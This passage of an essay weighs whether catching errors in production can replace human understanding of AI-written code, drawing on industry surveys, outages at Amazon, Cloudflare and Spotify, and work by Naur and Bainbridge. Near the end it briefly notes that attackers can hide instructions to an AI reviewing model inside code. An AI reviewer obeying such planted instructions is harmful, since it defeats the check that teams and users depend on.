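The number of separate systems the changes touch also matters. Spotify runs nearly 3,000 production services, and 50 changes spread over 50 unconnected services are much easier to trace than 50 changes to one service. Real services call each other, though, so the separation is never complete.

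The number of users also limits how many changes a team can test. Spotify's *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?*, a post on the blog of its experimentation product, quotes someone from Meta as saying that the company already "can't really test everything that we want". That was before AI coding tools added to the number of ideas to test. According to the same post, Spotify rolls back 42% of the experiments it runs with the product. An experiment can fail because users did not benefit from a feature, so the 42% is not a rate of faulty code. Still, a team that skips the experiments will probably keep many changes it would otherwise have reversed.

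### Do teams that use more AI have more failures?

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, publishes an annual study of how organisations build and release software. In 2025 it renamed the study to put AI in the title (DORA, 2025). That year's study draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025).

DORA measures instability in two ways (RedMonk, 2025). The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and the rework rate is the share that are unplanned and made because of a problem in production. According to LeadDev, teams that used AI much more also had a higher change failure rate.

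DORA expresses its effects in standard deviations, as TechTarget reports. This measures them against how much respondents differ from one another, so a reader can't convert the increase into a number of extra outages. The survey also can't show that AI caused the failures, since a team under pressure to deliver might both use more AI and release more carelessly. Google has a reason to play down bad news about AI coding tools because it sells them, but DORA still published this finding.

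More deployments mean more failures for the safeguards to catch, even if the failure rate stays constant. At a 2% failure rate, a team that deploys ten times a day has a failure every five days on average, and one that deploys 50 times a day has one every day.

Harvey and DeBellis interpret the results to mean that AI amplifies what is already there, so strong teams improve and struggling teams get worse. DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment from AI continues this theme and describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months before output rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Viktor Farcic, who appears on that podcast, suggests that AI has this amplifying effect because an agent reads how a team already works and produces more of the same. For example, if the existing tests sometimes fail for no reason, the agent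 writes more tests like them.

Faros disputes that strong teams have any such protection. Its report covers 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams over about two years, and it uses records from the teams' own systems instead of a survey. For each team, it compares the two quarters with the least AI use with the two quarters with the most. These were the average changes:

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
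|---|---|
| Incidents per merged pull request | +243% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16% |
| Size of a pull request | +51% |

The more than threefold rise in incidents per pull request doesn't fit the other figures. If incidents rose by 58% and merged pull requests by 16%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. A rise that large would require the number of merged pull requests to have fallen by more than half. The team sizes may have changed, or the figures may come from different sets of teams. If the reported rise is an average of percentage changes, a few teams that began with almost no incidents could also dominate it.

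Pull requests also grew in size faster than bugs grew in number, so bugs per changed line fell by about 15%, if the averages are taken at face value. The code itself may therefore have been no worse, but each change contained more of it and was harder to check. Faros acknowledges that it has not yet examined whether size explains most of the decline in quality.

Faros can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same two years, such as layoffs or better recording of incidents. It also reports only measures with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so any measure that stayed the same would not appear. The company sells software for analysing engineering work and recommends that its readers measure more.

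The figures also don't cover teams where agents do most of the work. At the teams Faros studied, agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests on their own initiative. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than half of all merged code, but a person can still read such code before submitting it. Faros predicts that every measure would come under ten times as much pressure without people in the loop, but it has no data on this. It did find that the number of pull requests merged without review by either a person or an AI rose by 31%. Faros doesn't give the starting number, but a rise of that size would take a team from 100 unreviewed changes a month to 131.

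CircleCI's figures are more encouraging. In its data from 22 million automated test runs in August 2026, the success rate on shared code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken code faster. The figures cover only failures that tests caught before release, so reliability in production could still have worsened. Still, they are evidence against the idea that quality falls steadily as AI use grows.

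The autumn 2026 surveys mostly record worry. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies that build critical software. Undo, the company behind the survey, sells debugging tools. In the previous six months, 81% of the leaders had experienced a production incident that they linked to AI coding tools. The survey gives no comparable figure for code that people wrote, and large companies often have incidents.

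The same survey comes closer than the others to measuring unread code. The leaders' impression was that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before the engineering team fully understands it. The share that no one has read could be lower, because a person can read code without fully understanding it. It could also be higher, because hasty approvals look like reviews to a manager.

*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains study in which teams reported pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) covers a study that found checking had not kept up with the amount of AI-generated code.

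A company could get much better evidence from its own releases by choosing at random which low-risk changes a person reads before the merge, then comparing how often the read and unread changes fail in production. If 2% of the read changes and 4% of the unread ones failed, the company would need about 1,140 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 changes a day, that takes about six and a half weeks. The failure counts would still leave out latent defects and errors that nobody noticed.

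### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One lasted nearly six hours, during which customers could not complete purchases or look up prices and account details. Amazon said that outage involved an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

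*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document for a meeting about the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, also wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

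Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the outages. It says only one incident involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems then let the mistake affect more than it should have.

Both accounts could be largely true. A change that a person wrote on an agent's advice is arguably AI-assisted, even though no AI wrote the code. Amazon's denial also covers one week's outages, while the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months. But the early draft may have been wrong, in which case deleting the reference was the right correction.

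The two sides also disagree about what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical retail systems. Of the shop's three choices, this is a queue for the systems where a failure would do the most damage.

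A similar dispute arose earlier, in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). GeekWire called Amazon's rebuttal unusually pointed. In the explanation quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon admitted that a tool that shows customers their cloud costs was interrupted in one of AWS's 39 regions in December 2025. It blamed a person who had misconfigured the access controls and said the alleged second outage never affected AWS.

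Amazon told The Register that it had seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools. It has not released data that would let anyone check this claim, as The Register noted in a passage quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

The distinction between an AI tool that writes bad code and one that misreads old documentation is useful for choosing safeguards, although Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, is sarcastic about it. A colleague who read the code might not have noticed that the advice behind it was out of date, but a small blast radius would have limited the damage either way.

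The argument over Amazon is about who or what wrote the changes, and it doesn't settle whether anybody read them. Similarly, Microsoft explained in its report on the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 how the code failed, but not how closely anyone had read it before its release in July.

None of the published accounts of the outages at CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Amazon traces the failure to unread code. This is weak evidence that unread code is safe, because companies rarely disclose who read a faulty change. Anthropic disclosed that several people had reviewed the change behind its March 2026 bug in Claude Code.

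### Merging without a reader at Spotify

Spotify was merging changes without a human reader well before coding agents became common. Its production code was growing seven times as fast as its number of engineers, who were spending more and more time on maintenance. So Spotify built a system that makes the same kind of change, such as upgrading a library or closing a security hole, across hundreds or thousands of programs at once. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million pull requests from this system so far, most of them merged without human involvement.

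Automatic safety checks replace the human reader. That works better for maintenance than it would for the shop's discount calculation, because a program should normally behave the same after a library upgrade as it did before. The old version's output can therefore serve as the right answer for every test and every copied request, but a new feature has no old output to compare against.

For over a year, Spotify has also used agents for more complex maintenance, including a three-day upgrade of Java across its backend services. Singer, who heads technology at Spotify, reports one failure. In 2026 an automated library upgrade passed all the checks but failed in production and affected users. Singer does not say whether an agent wrote it or a person read it, so it may not be a case of unread code. Spotify responded by strengthening its checks, expanding its capacity for rollbacks, and moving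 automated changes into working hours.

With AI-assisted development, Spotify has also more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Singer does not consider AI-assisted code inherently worse. But in the mobile app, each release can look healthy while small regressions build up over many releases or affect only certain phones. Spotify has had this problem for over a decade. It adds new measures after each decline in quality, and later declines appear in areas those measures don't cover. This cycle repeats more often with faster releases.

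AI has also made spare computing capacity harder to get, which indirectly weakens staged rollout. A team needs spare machines to run two versions side by side or to return quickly to the old one. Moving traffic between regions also takes spare capacity. When one of Spotify's regions fails, the company moves its traffic to another, and earlier in 2026 some of these moves caused problems that users noticed, because the receiving region had too little capacity.

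At Cloudflare, AI reviewers compare every change with a set of written rules, and a person must do an additional review of any change that appears to break one. One rule forbids a command that stops the program when a value is missing. The November 2025 outage began with such a command. Cloudflare believes the rules would have blocked the code behind both of its 2025 outages. That is likely, since it wrote the rules after studying those outages. But a new kind of mistake might not break any of the rules, and the change would then not get the additional review.

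### Agents that look for the cause and reverse the change

An automatic rollback doesn't need a diagnosis first, because someone can work out the cause later. Agents could help where rolling back without a diagnosis fails, such as when 50 changes overlap or when problems start months after the release.

To identify the faulty change, an agent needs a list of the active changes, a record of how far each had spread at every moment, and the errors separated by version. It can go through these much faster than a person, but it can also get the answer wrong. In Undo's survey, 93% of the engineering leaders said that an AI hallucination, meaning a confident but false statement, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. This figure shows that misdiagnosis is widespread, but it isn't an error rate, because a company counts the same whether an agent was wrong once in a thousand incidents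 or every week.

An unreliable agent can still save time if the team tests its answer. Suppose there are 50 suspect changes and each test takes 20 minutes, so that finding the bad change by repeatedly halving the list takes two hours. The team first turns off the one change that the agent suspects. If the agent is right 60% of the time, the search takes 68 minutes on average, because the test takes 20 minutes and the team needs the two-hour search in only 40% of cases. Asking the agent saves time on average if it is right more than about one time in six.

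The saving disappears if the team accepts the diagnosis without testing it. This is a particular danger with unread code, because there may be no engineer who knows the code well enough to doubt the agent's explanation. An agent can also give bad advice by reasoning correctly from an outdated document, as with the wiki at Amazon.

An agent that can act also needs limits on what it may do. Amazon said its December 2025 interruption happened because a person had misconfigured the access controls, and an agent with more access than its task requires can do a lot of damage quickly. The shop could let an agent turn off any feature flag still being rolled out, because the old code is handling most customers and the team can turn the flag back on. Returning to a version from several months ago is riskier, as Knight Capital found, so a person should approve that after checking that the old code can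 handle today's orders.

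## Can finding errors in production replace understanding the code first?

A person who approves a return to an old version has to know what that version expects of today's orders. If a team reads none of its code, there may be nobody who knows. The argument that such a team can still release safely goes roughly like this:

1. Reading never caught every error.
2. Production reveals errors that no reader would have predicted.
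3. Staged rollout limits the harm those errors do.
4. The team can reverse a bad change quickly.
5. So if the system's measured behaviour is good, nobody needs to understand the code.

Few people defend the whole argument, and the three sources discussed here all keep some check before release. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to language models writing, testing and reviewing software by themselves, but doesn't claim that anyone has achieved this yet. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* ranks observing the running system above reading its code, but rejects treating production as a test environment. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, calls mandatory human review redundant, but wants other AI agents to examine every change before the merge.

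### Readers miss errors too

The first premise is true. The usual evidence is Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched 17 employees from 16 product teams review code, interviewed them, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most popular reason for reviewing, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. But only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors, and five were about security. Twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as removing unused code, as pointed out defects.

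Monperrus cites this study to argue that human review delivers little, which goes further than the data. Bacchelli and Bird counted comments but not the defects in the code, so their figures don't give a detection rate. They also attributed the shortage of deep comments to a lack of understanding. The programmers they surveyed said that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 82% said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback. The main difference was that it went deeper. The study is therefore stronger evidence against superficial review than against human review in general.

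Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much familiarity with code helps people find errors in it. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote a short piece of Java code alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third task. The experimenters then planted four or five errors in the code for each task and asked the participants to find them.

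| Code | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

On these small tasks, the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching for errors. The tradeoff could be different for a large program that somebody returns to after six months. Even readers who had never seen the code found two thirds of the errors, but a real reviewer would probably do worse, because these readers knew there were errors to find.

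Seemann's standard is that the new process only has to beat the human one. A team with human readers can also use a canary, so a fair comparison has to include canaries on both sides and look at how much the readers add. Suppose the canary catches 80% of errors and a reader catches half. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10%, while the canary alone misses 20%. For an error that doesn't show in the canary, like the online shop's €72 price, the reader's 50% chance of catching it may be the only protection before release.

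### Production shows what happened, but somebody has to know what should have happened

The second premise is also true. Few readers would have predicted the lock contention behind the November 2026 Microsoft 365 outage.

To recognise an error, though, the team has to compare what happened with what it expected. Seemann describes software engineering as rapid feedback on predictions that could turn out to be false. One such prediction is "A €100 basket costs €70". If the running system charges €72, the team can observe that amount, but somebody has to supply the expected price of €70.

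A defender of the argument can reply that the €70 comes from the shop's own rule, so the team has to understand its business but doesn't have to read the code. That reply works for this error, because an invariant about the value of a voucher would expose it. It works less well when the danger lies in how the program is written. CrowdStrike's sensor supplied 20 values where the definition listed 21 fields. Someone could have worked out that the 21st field needed a test by comparing the definition with the code, but not from expertise in the attacks the sensor was looking for.

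*Owning Code in the Age of AI* proposes recording how people use a system and replaying it in an isolated copy, so that failures don't affect users. This keeps much of the value of production evidence. But like shadow traffic, it doesn't provide correct outputs to check a new feature against.

### Small stages and quick reversals

The third and fourth premises hold for errors that become visible early and cause repairable damage. Seemann distinguishes benign errors that the company can correct afterwards, such as a wrongly applied discount, from serious ones, such as those that lose a spacecraft or deliver a fatal dose of radiation. Staged rollout works well for benign errors, but a serious error can harm too many people even in a canary release to 1% of users.

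Both premises can fail for a latent defect, like the shop's fault with overlapping sales. By the time the defect causes harm, every customer has the new code and the change may be hard to reverse.

The best reply is that most changes to most software can do only benign damage, and a team can handle the others differently. That is reasonable, but it concedes that finding errors in production can't replace understanding the code first in every case. Somebody still has to understand the system well enough to tell which changes need different handling.

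Even if the first four premises held for every change, the conclusion would still depend on another premise, that people need to understand code only to catch errors. They also use their understanding to predict what a program will do in conditions nobody has tried, choose what to measure, repair faults that a rollback can't fix, and take responsibility for the result.

### What a programmer knows beyond the text

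Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. Naur called this knowledge a "theory", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory of an activity can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows which part of the world each piece of code deals with, why the code is the way it is, and how to fit in a change.

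A programmer at the shop might know that the voucher comes off last because the sale changes the price, while the voucher is a way of paying it. That programmer can predict what should happen when the shop introduces gift cards or runs two sales at once, and can use the same knowledge to decide what to measure, including the voucher invariant.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. One group of programmers wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for a larger language and a different machine. The second group had the code, full documentation and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored features that the documentation discussed at length, and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers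 later took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, which is a problem for the conclusion that measured behaviour is enough. A good solution and a bad patch can produce identical telemetry on the day of release. The difference appears later, when somebody has to change the program again.

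The compiler story is one anecdote, though, and Naur drew a very strong conclusion from such cases. He argued that a new team can't recover the theory of a program from its code and documentation alone. Yet programmers do, with effort, take over old systems whose authors have left, and coding agents routinely change large programs they had no part in writing. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) makes the more modest claim that people can fail to build a theory when they accept an agent's changes without working out how each one fits the rest of the code.

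Researchers now call the resulting gap cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources on it, mostly articles by working programmers. One source points out that when an engineer leaves, some of what they knew survives in notes, messages and memory, but when an agent's session ends, what it worked out is lost unless somebody saved it. Many of the sources therefore recommend recording why the team made a change and which alternatives it rejected.

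Naur also thought that a team without the theory would often do better to discard the program and solve the problem from scratch. Agents make that much less work than it was in 1985. But the new program would have no record of working in production, so the team would lose the evidence it relies on in place of understanding.

### The engineer who has to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a similar difficulty in automated factories and aircraft cockpits. Automation leaves the human operator to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Alarms are better at catching faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails.

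Taking over demands more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong, and that skill fades without practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken by an alert has to act without that preparation.

In a staged rollout, software automatically rolls back most ordinary bad releases. Engineers handle the faults that a rollback can't fix, so they get the hardest cases and little practice on easy ones. During the Microsoft 365 outage, Microsoft's engineers had to write and install new code while users waited for their email. If nobody had read a team's code, the team would have to read it before writing a fix.

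One of the sources in Tavantzis and colleagues contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If they are right, and each of the shop's 50 daily changes would take half an hour to read properly, reading them all would take 25 hours a day. Skipping the reading could then save working time even with a four-hour investigation every day. But customers would be without the service for four hours instead of ten minutes.

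Agents can do much of the investigation. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found that some developers who no longer understood their code handed diagnosis and repair back to agents and relied on regression tests, which check that existing features still work. That may be enough for familiar kinds of fault, but the tests contain only cases a person or agent has already thought of. A person who has to approve the repair is also in a position that Bainbridge called impossible. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a human can't reliably tell which ones to accept.

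Practice is part of the remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator. Cloudflare held a company-wide engineering drill on 7 April 2026 in which more than 200 people practised using the emergency routes into its systems. A software team could plant a fault in a test system every week and have an engineer find it without an agent's help.

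Such exercises can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so they have to teach general ways of investigating. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. The engineers who now supervise agents mostly learned by writing code themselves, so software teams may face the same problem.

### Who answers for code that nobody read?

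A company can owe compensation for faulty software no matter who or what wrote it. Personal responsibility is less clear, but Seemann expects courts to look for the person who signed off on the release.

An earlier post on Seemann's blog, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), gives the example of James Robert Liang, an engineer who received a prison sentence for his part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The comparison is limited because Volkswagen designed its software to cheat. Someone who releases unread code usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, so a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable not to read it.

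Seemann expects people to accept the risk. In June 2026 the Danish traffic authority approved Tesla's driver-assistance system on the condition that the driver remains responsible for the car and pays attention. If Bainbridge is right about attention, meeting that condition will get harder as the system improves. Similarly, an engineer who approves 50 agent-written changes a day is responsible for them but has no realistic way to exercise that responsibility.

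Monperrus would keep a named person responsible for regulated code, and would address ethical questions when setting requirements and by monitoring the system after release. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* suggests that responsibility could become a kind of stewardship, in which an engineer owns a system by understanding how it behaves, monitoring its health, responding when it breaks and improving its design. This fits how large systems already work, since no one person knows every line. But the engineer would still need to understand the system as a whole.

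Someone who has not read the code can vouch for less than a reviewer can, but they can honestly state which rules the team tested, which checks passed, how many customers the change could reach at each stage, and that nobody read the code. A team that skips reading should record these facts, because an approval that looks like a review misleads everyone who later relies on it, including the engineers who have to repair the system.

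### Would coding rules have stopped Cloudflare's outages?

Cloudflare claims that its coding rules would have blocked the code behind both of its 2025 outages. The claim is convincing for the November outage, since one rule bans the command that stopped the servers. Another rule covers the December fault by requiring every service to check that whatever it depends on is in the expected state.

But the December code had been in place for years. A merge check would have helped only if the rule had existed when that code was merged, or if Cloudflare had also applied the rule to old code.

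Even so, this is good evidence for checking code before it merges, when a mistake leads only to a rejected change. It doesn't show that a human has to read the code, because AI reviewers do most of the enforcement. A simple pattern-matching program could even enforce the ban on a single command without AI.

Cloudflare's specialists apply their understanding earlier, when they write the rules, some of them after studying an incident. Each rule can then protect thousands of later changes that nobody reads closely.

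The outages test staged rollout, telemetry and rollback, but they are poor evidence of what happens when nobody reads the code. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes the software that failed in November 2026 as designed, written and reviewed in the traditional way, and reports Microsoft's statement that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. The published accounts of the earlier outages don't blame unread code either.

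Outages in reviewed software don't show how much review helps, because nobody has counted the outages that reviewers prevented. Woodruff argues that if reviewed software fails this badly, unreviewed code will do worse, but someone could use the same outages to argue that review is not worth much. Woodruff concedes that critics can't point to a single outage that AI-written code caused, and presents the argument as a warning about a growing risk.

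### Between reading everything and reading nothing

Human reviewers don't seem to be disappearing from public code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged agent-written changes in its GitHub sample had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the share for changes written by people. But the review was often not independent, because for 40% of agent-written changes the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. The records also can't show how carefully reviewers read the changes.

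A team can have people read only the riskiest changes. The sources in Tavantzis and colleagues single out authentication, payments, data deletion and changes to the structure of a database. If five of the shop's 50 daily changes fall into these groups, reading them takes two and a half hours, compared with 25 hours for all 50. Sorting the changes correctly is difficult. CrowdStrike treated its faulty file as configuration, and Cloudflare's engineers were only turning off a testing tool. Sorting changes by what they could break is therefore safer than sorting them by what they are supposed to do.

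Another option is for people to understand the specification and the design but not each line. At the shop, somebody would write down the rule

*price = 0.8 × basket − voucher, but never less than zero*

and check that the tests and measurements follow it. This covers the error that the telemetry didn't show, at a small fraction of the effort of reading all the code. It doesn't reveal where the code departs from the design, for example by ignoring a failed payment. Agarwal and colleagues also built a theory from 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions. It predicts that reviewers who look only at intent and architecture will gradually lose their understanding of the program, however carefully they work. The theory summarises what programmers believe, and nobody has tested it yet.

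AI review can cover every change, but a single reviewer like Anthropic's misses many bugs, and adding more helps little if they all miss the same ones. Monperrus recommends using different models and instructions, and accepting a change only if all reviewers agree. Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing model in the code, a danger human readers don't face. Nobody has a complete defence against this.

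The strongest automatic check is a machine-checked proof. A programmer or an agent writes a mathematical argument that the code meets its specification for every possible input, and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. Nobody has to trust the agent or read its proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a mistake. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof, roughly 200,000 lines long, for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code.

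A proof shows that the code matches its specification, so it won't catch a mistake in the specification itself. If somebody mistakenly writes the shop's rule as 0.8 × (basket − voucher), the checker will confirm that the code always charges €72. The proof also covers only what the specification mentions, and specifications often leave out speed and behaviour under heavy load. A person still has to read the specification, although it may be far shorter than the code.

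Which of these is worth doing depends on the software:

| Safeguard | Web page layout | Payment system | Kernel driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reading | Rarely | Code that calculates or moves money | Every change |
| Human understanding of the design | How the page should look and work | Rules for prices, refunds and access | Hardware, memory and recovery from failure |
| AI review | Usually enough | In addition to a reader | In addition to a reader |
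| Machine-checked proof | Not worth the effort | Price rules and account balances | Memory safety, where practical |
| Staged rollout | Main protection | Needed, with daily reconciliation | Needed, on many kinds of hardware |

For the layout of a web page, finding errors in production can largely replace understanding the code. Mistakes are usually visible, customers lose little, and a rollback restores the page. Looking at the finished page is a better test than reading the code that produces it. The team should still test the page with a screen reader, since a small canary may include few blind customers. It also needs an automatic check that a change labeled as layout affects only layout. If the agent also adds a script to the payment page, the change belongs in a riskier group.

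Someone needs to read the code that handles money in a payment system, because every measurement can look normal while the amounts are wrong. At the shop, that code may be only a few hundred lines. Proofs suit it well, since rules such as "the refund never exceeds the payment" are short and exact. For the screens around it, the shop can rely mostly on AI review and a canary. The payment code still needs the other safeguards too, because a reader can't predict when the payment company will have an outage.

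Kernel drivers, which let the operating system control hardware, are the worst code to release without anyone reading it, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. People reading code are poor at spotting faults that depend on the exact timing of several processor cores, so drivers need automatic analysis and tests on varied hardware as well as human review.

Linux automatically applies a strict check to kernel programs written for a system called eBPF. Before a program runs, a verifier examines the paths it could take and rejects it if it might read memory outside its limits, as CrowdStrike's sensor did on Windows. This works because eBPF programs have to be small and follow tight restrictions, which most drivers don't. For most drivers, the team can instead move as much code as possible out of the kernel and have a person read the rest.
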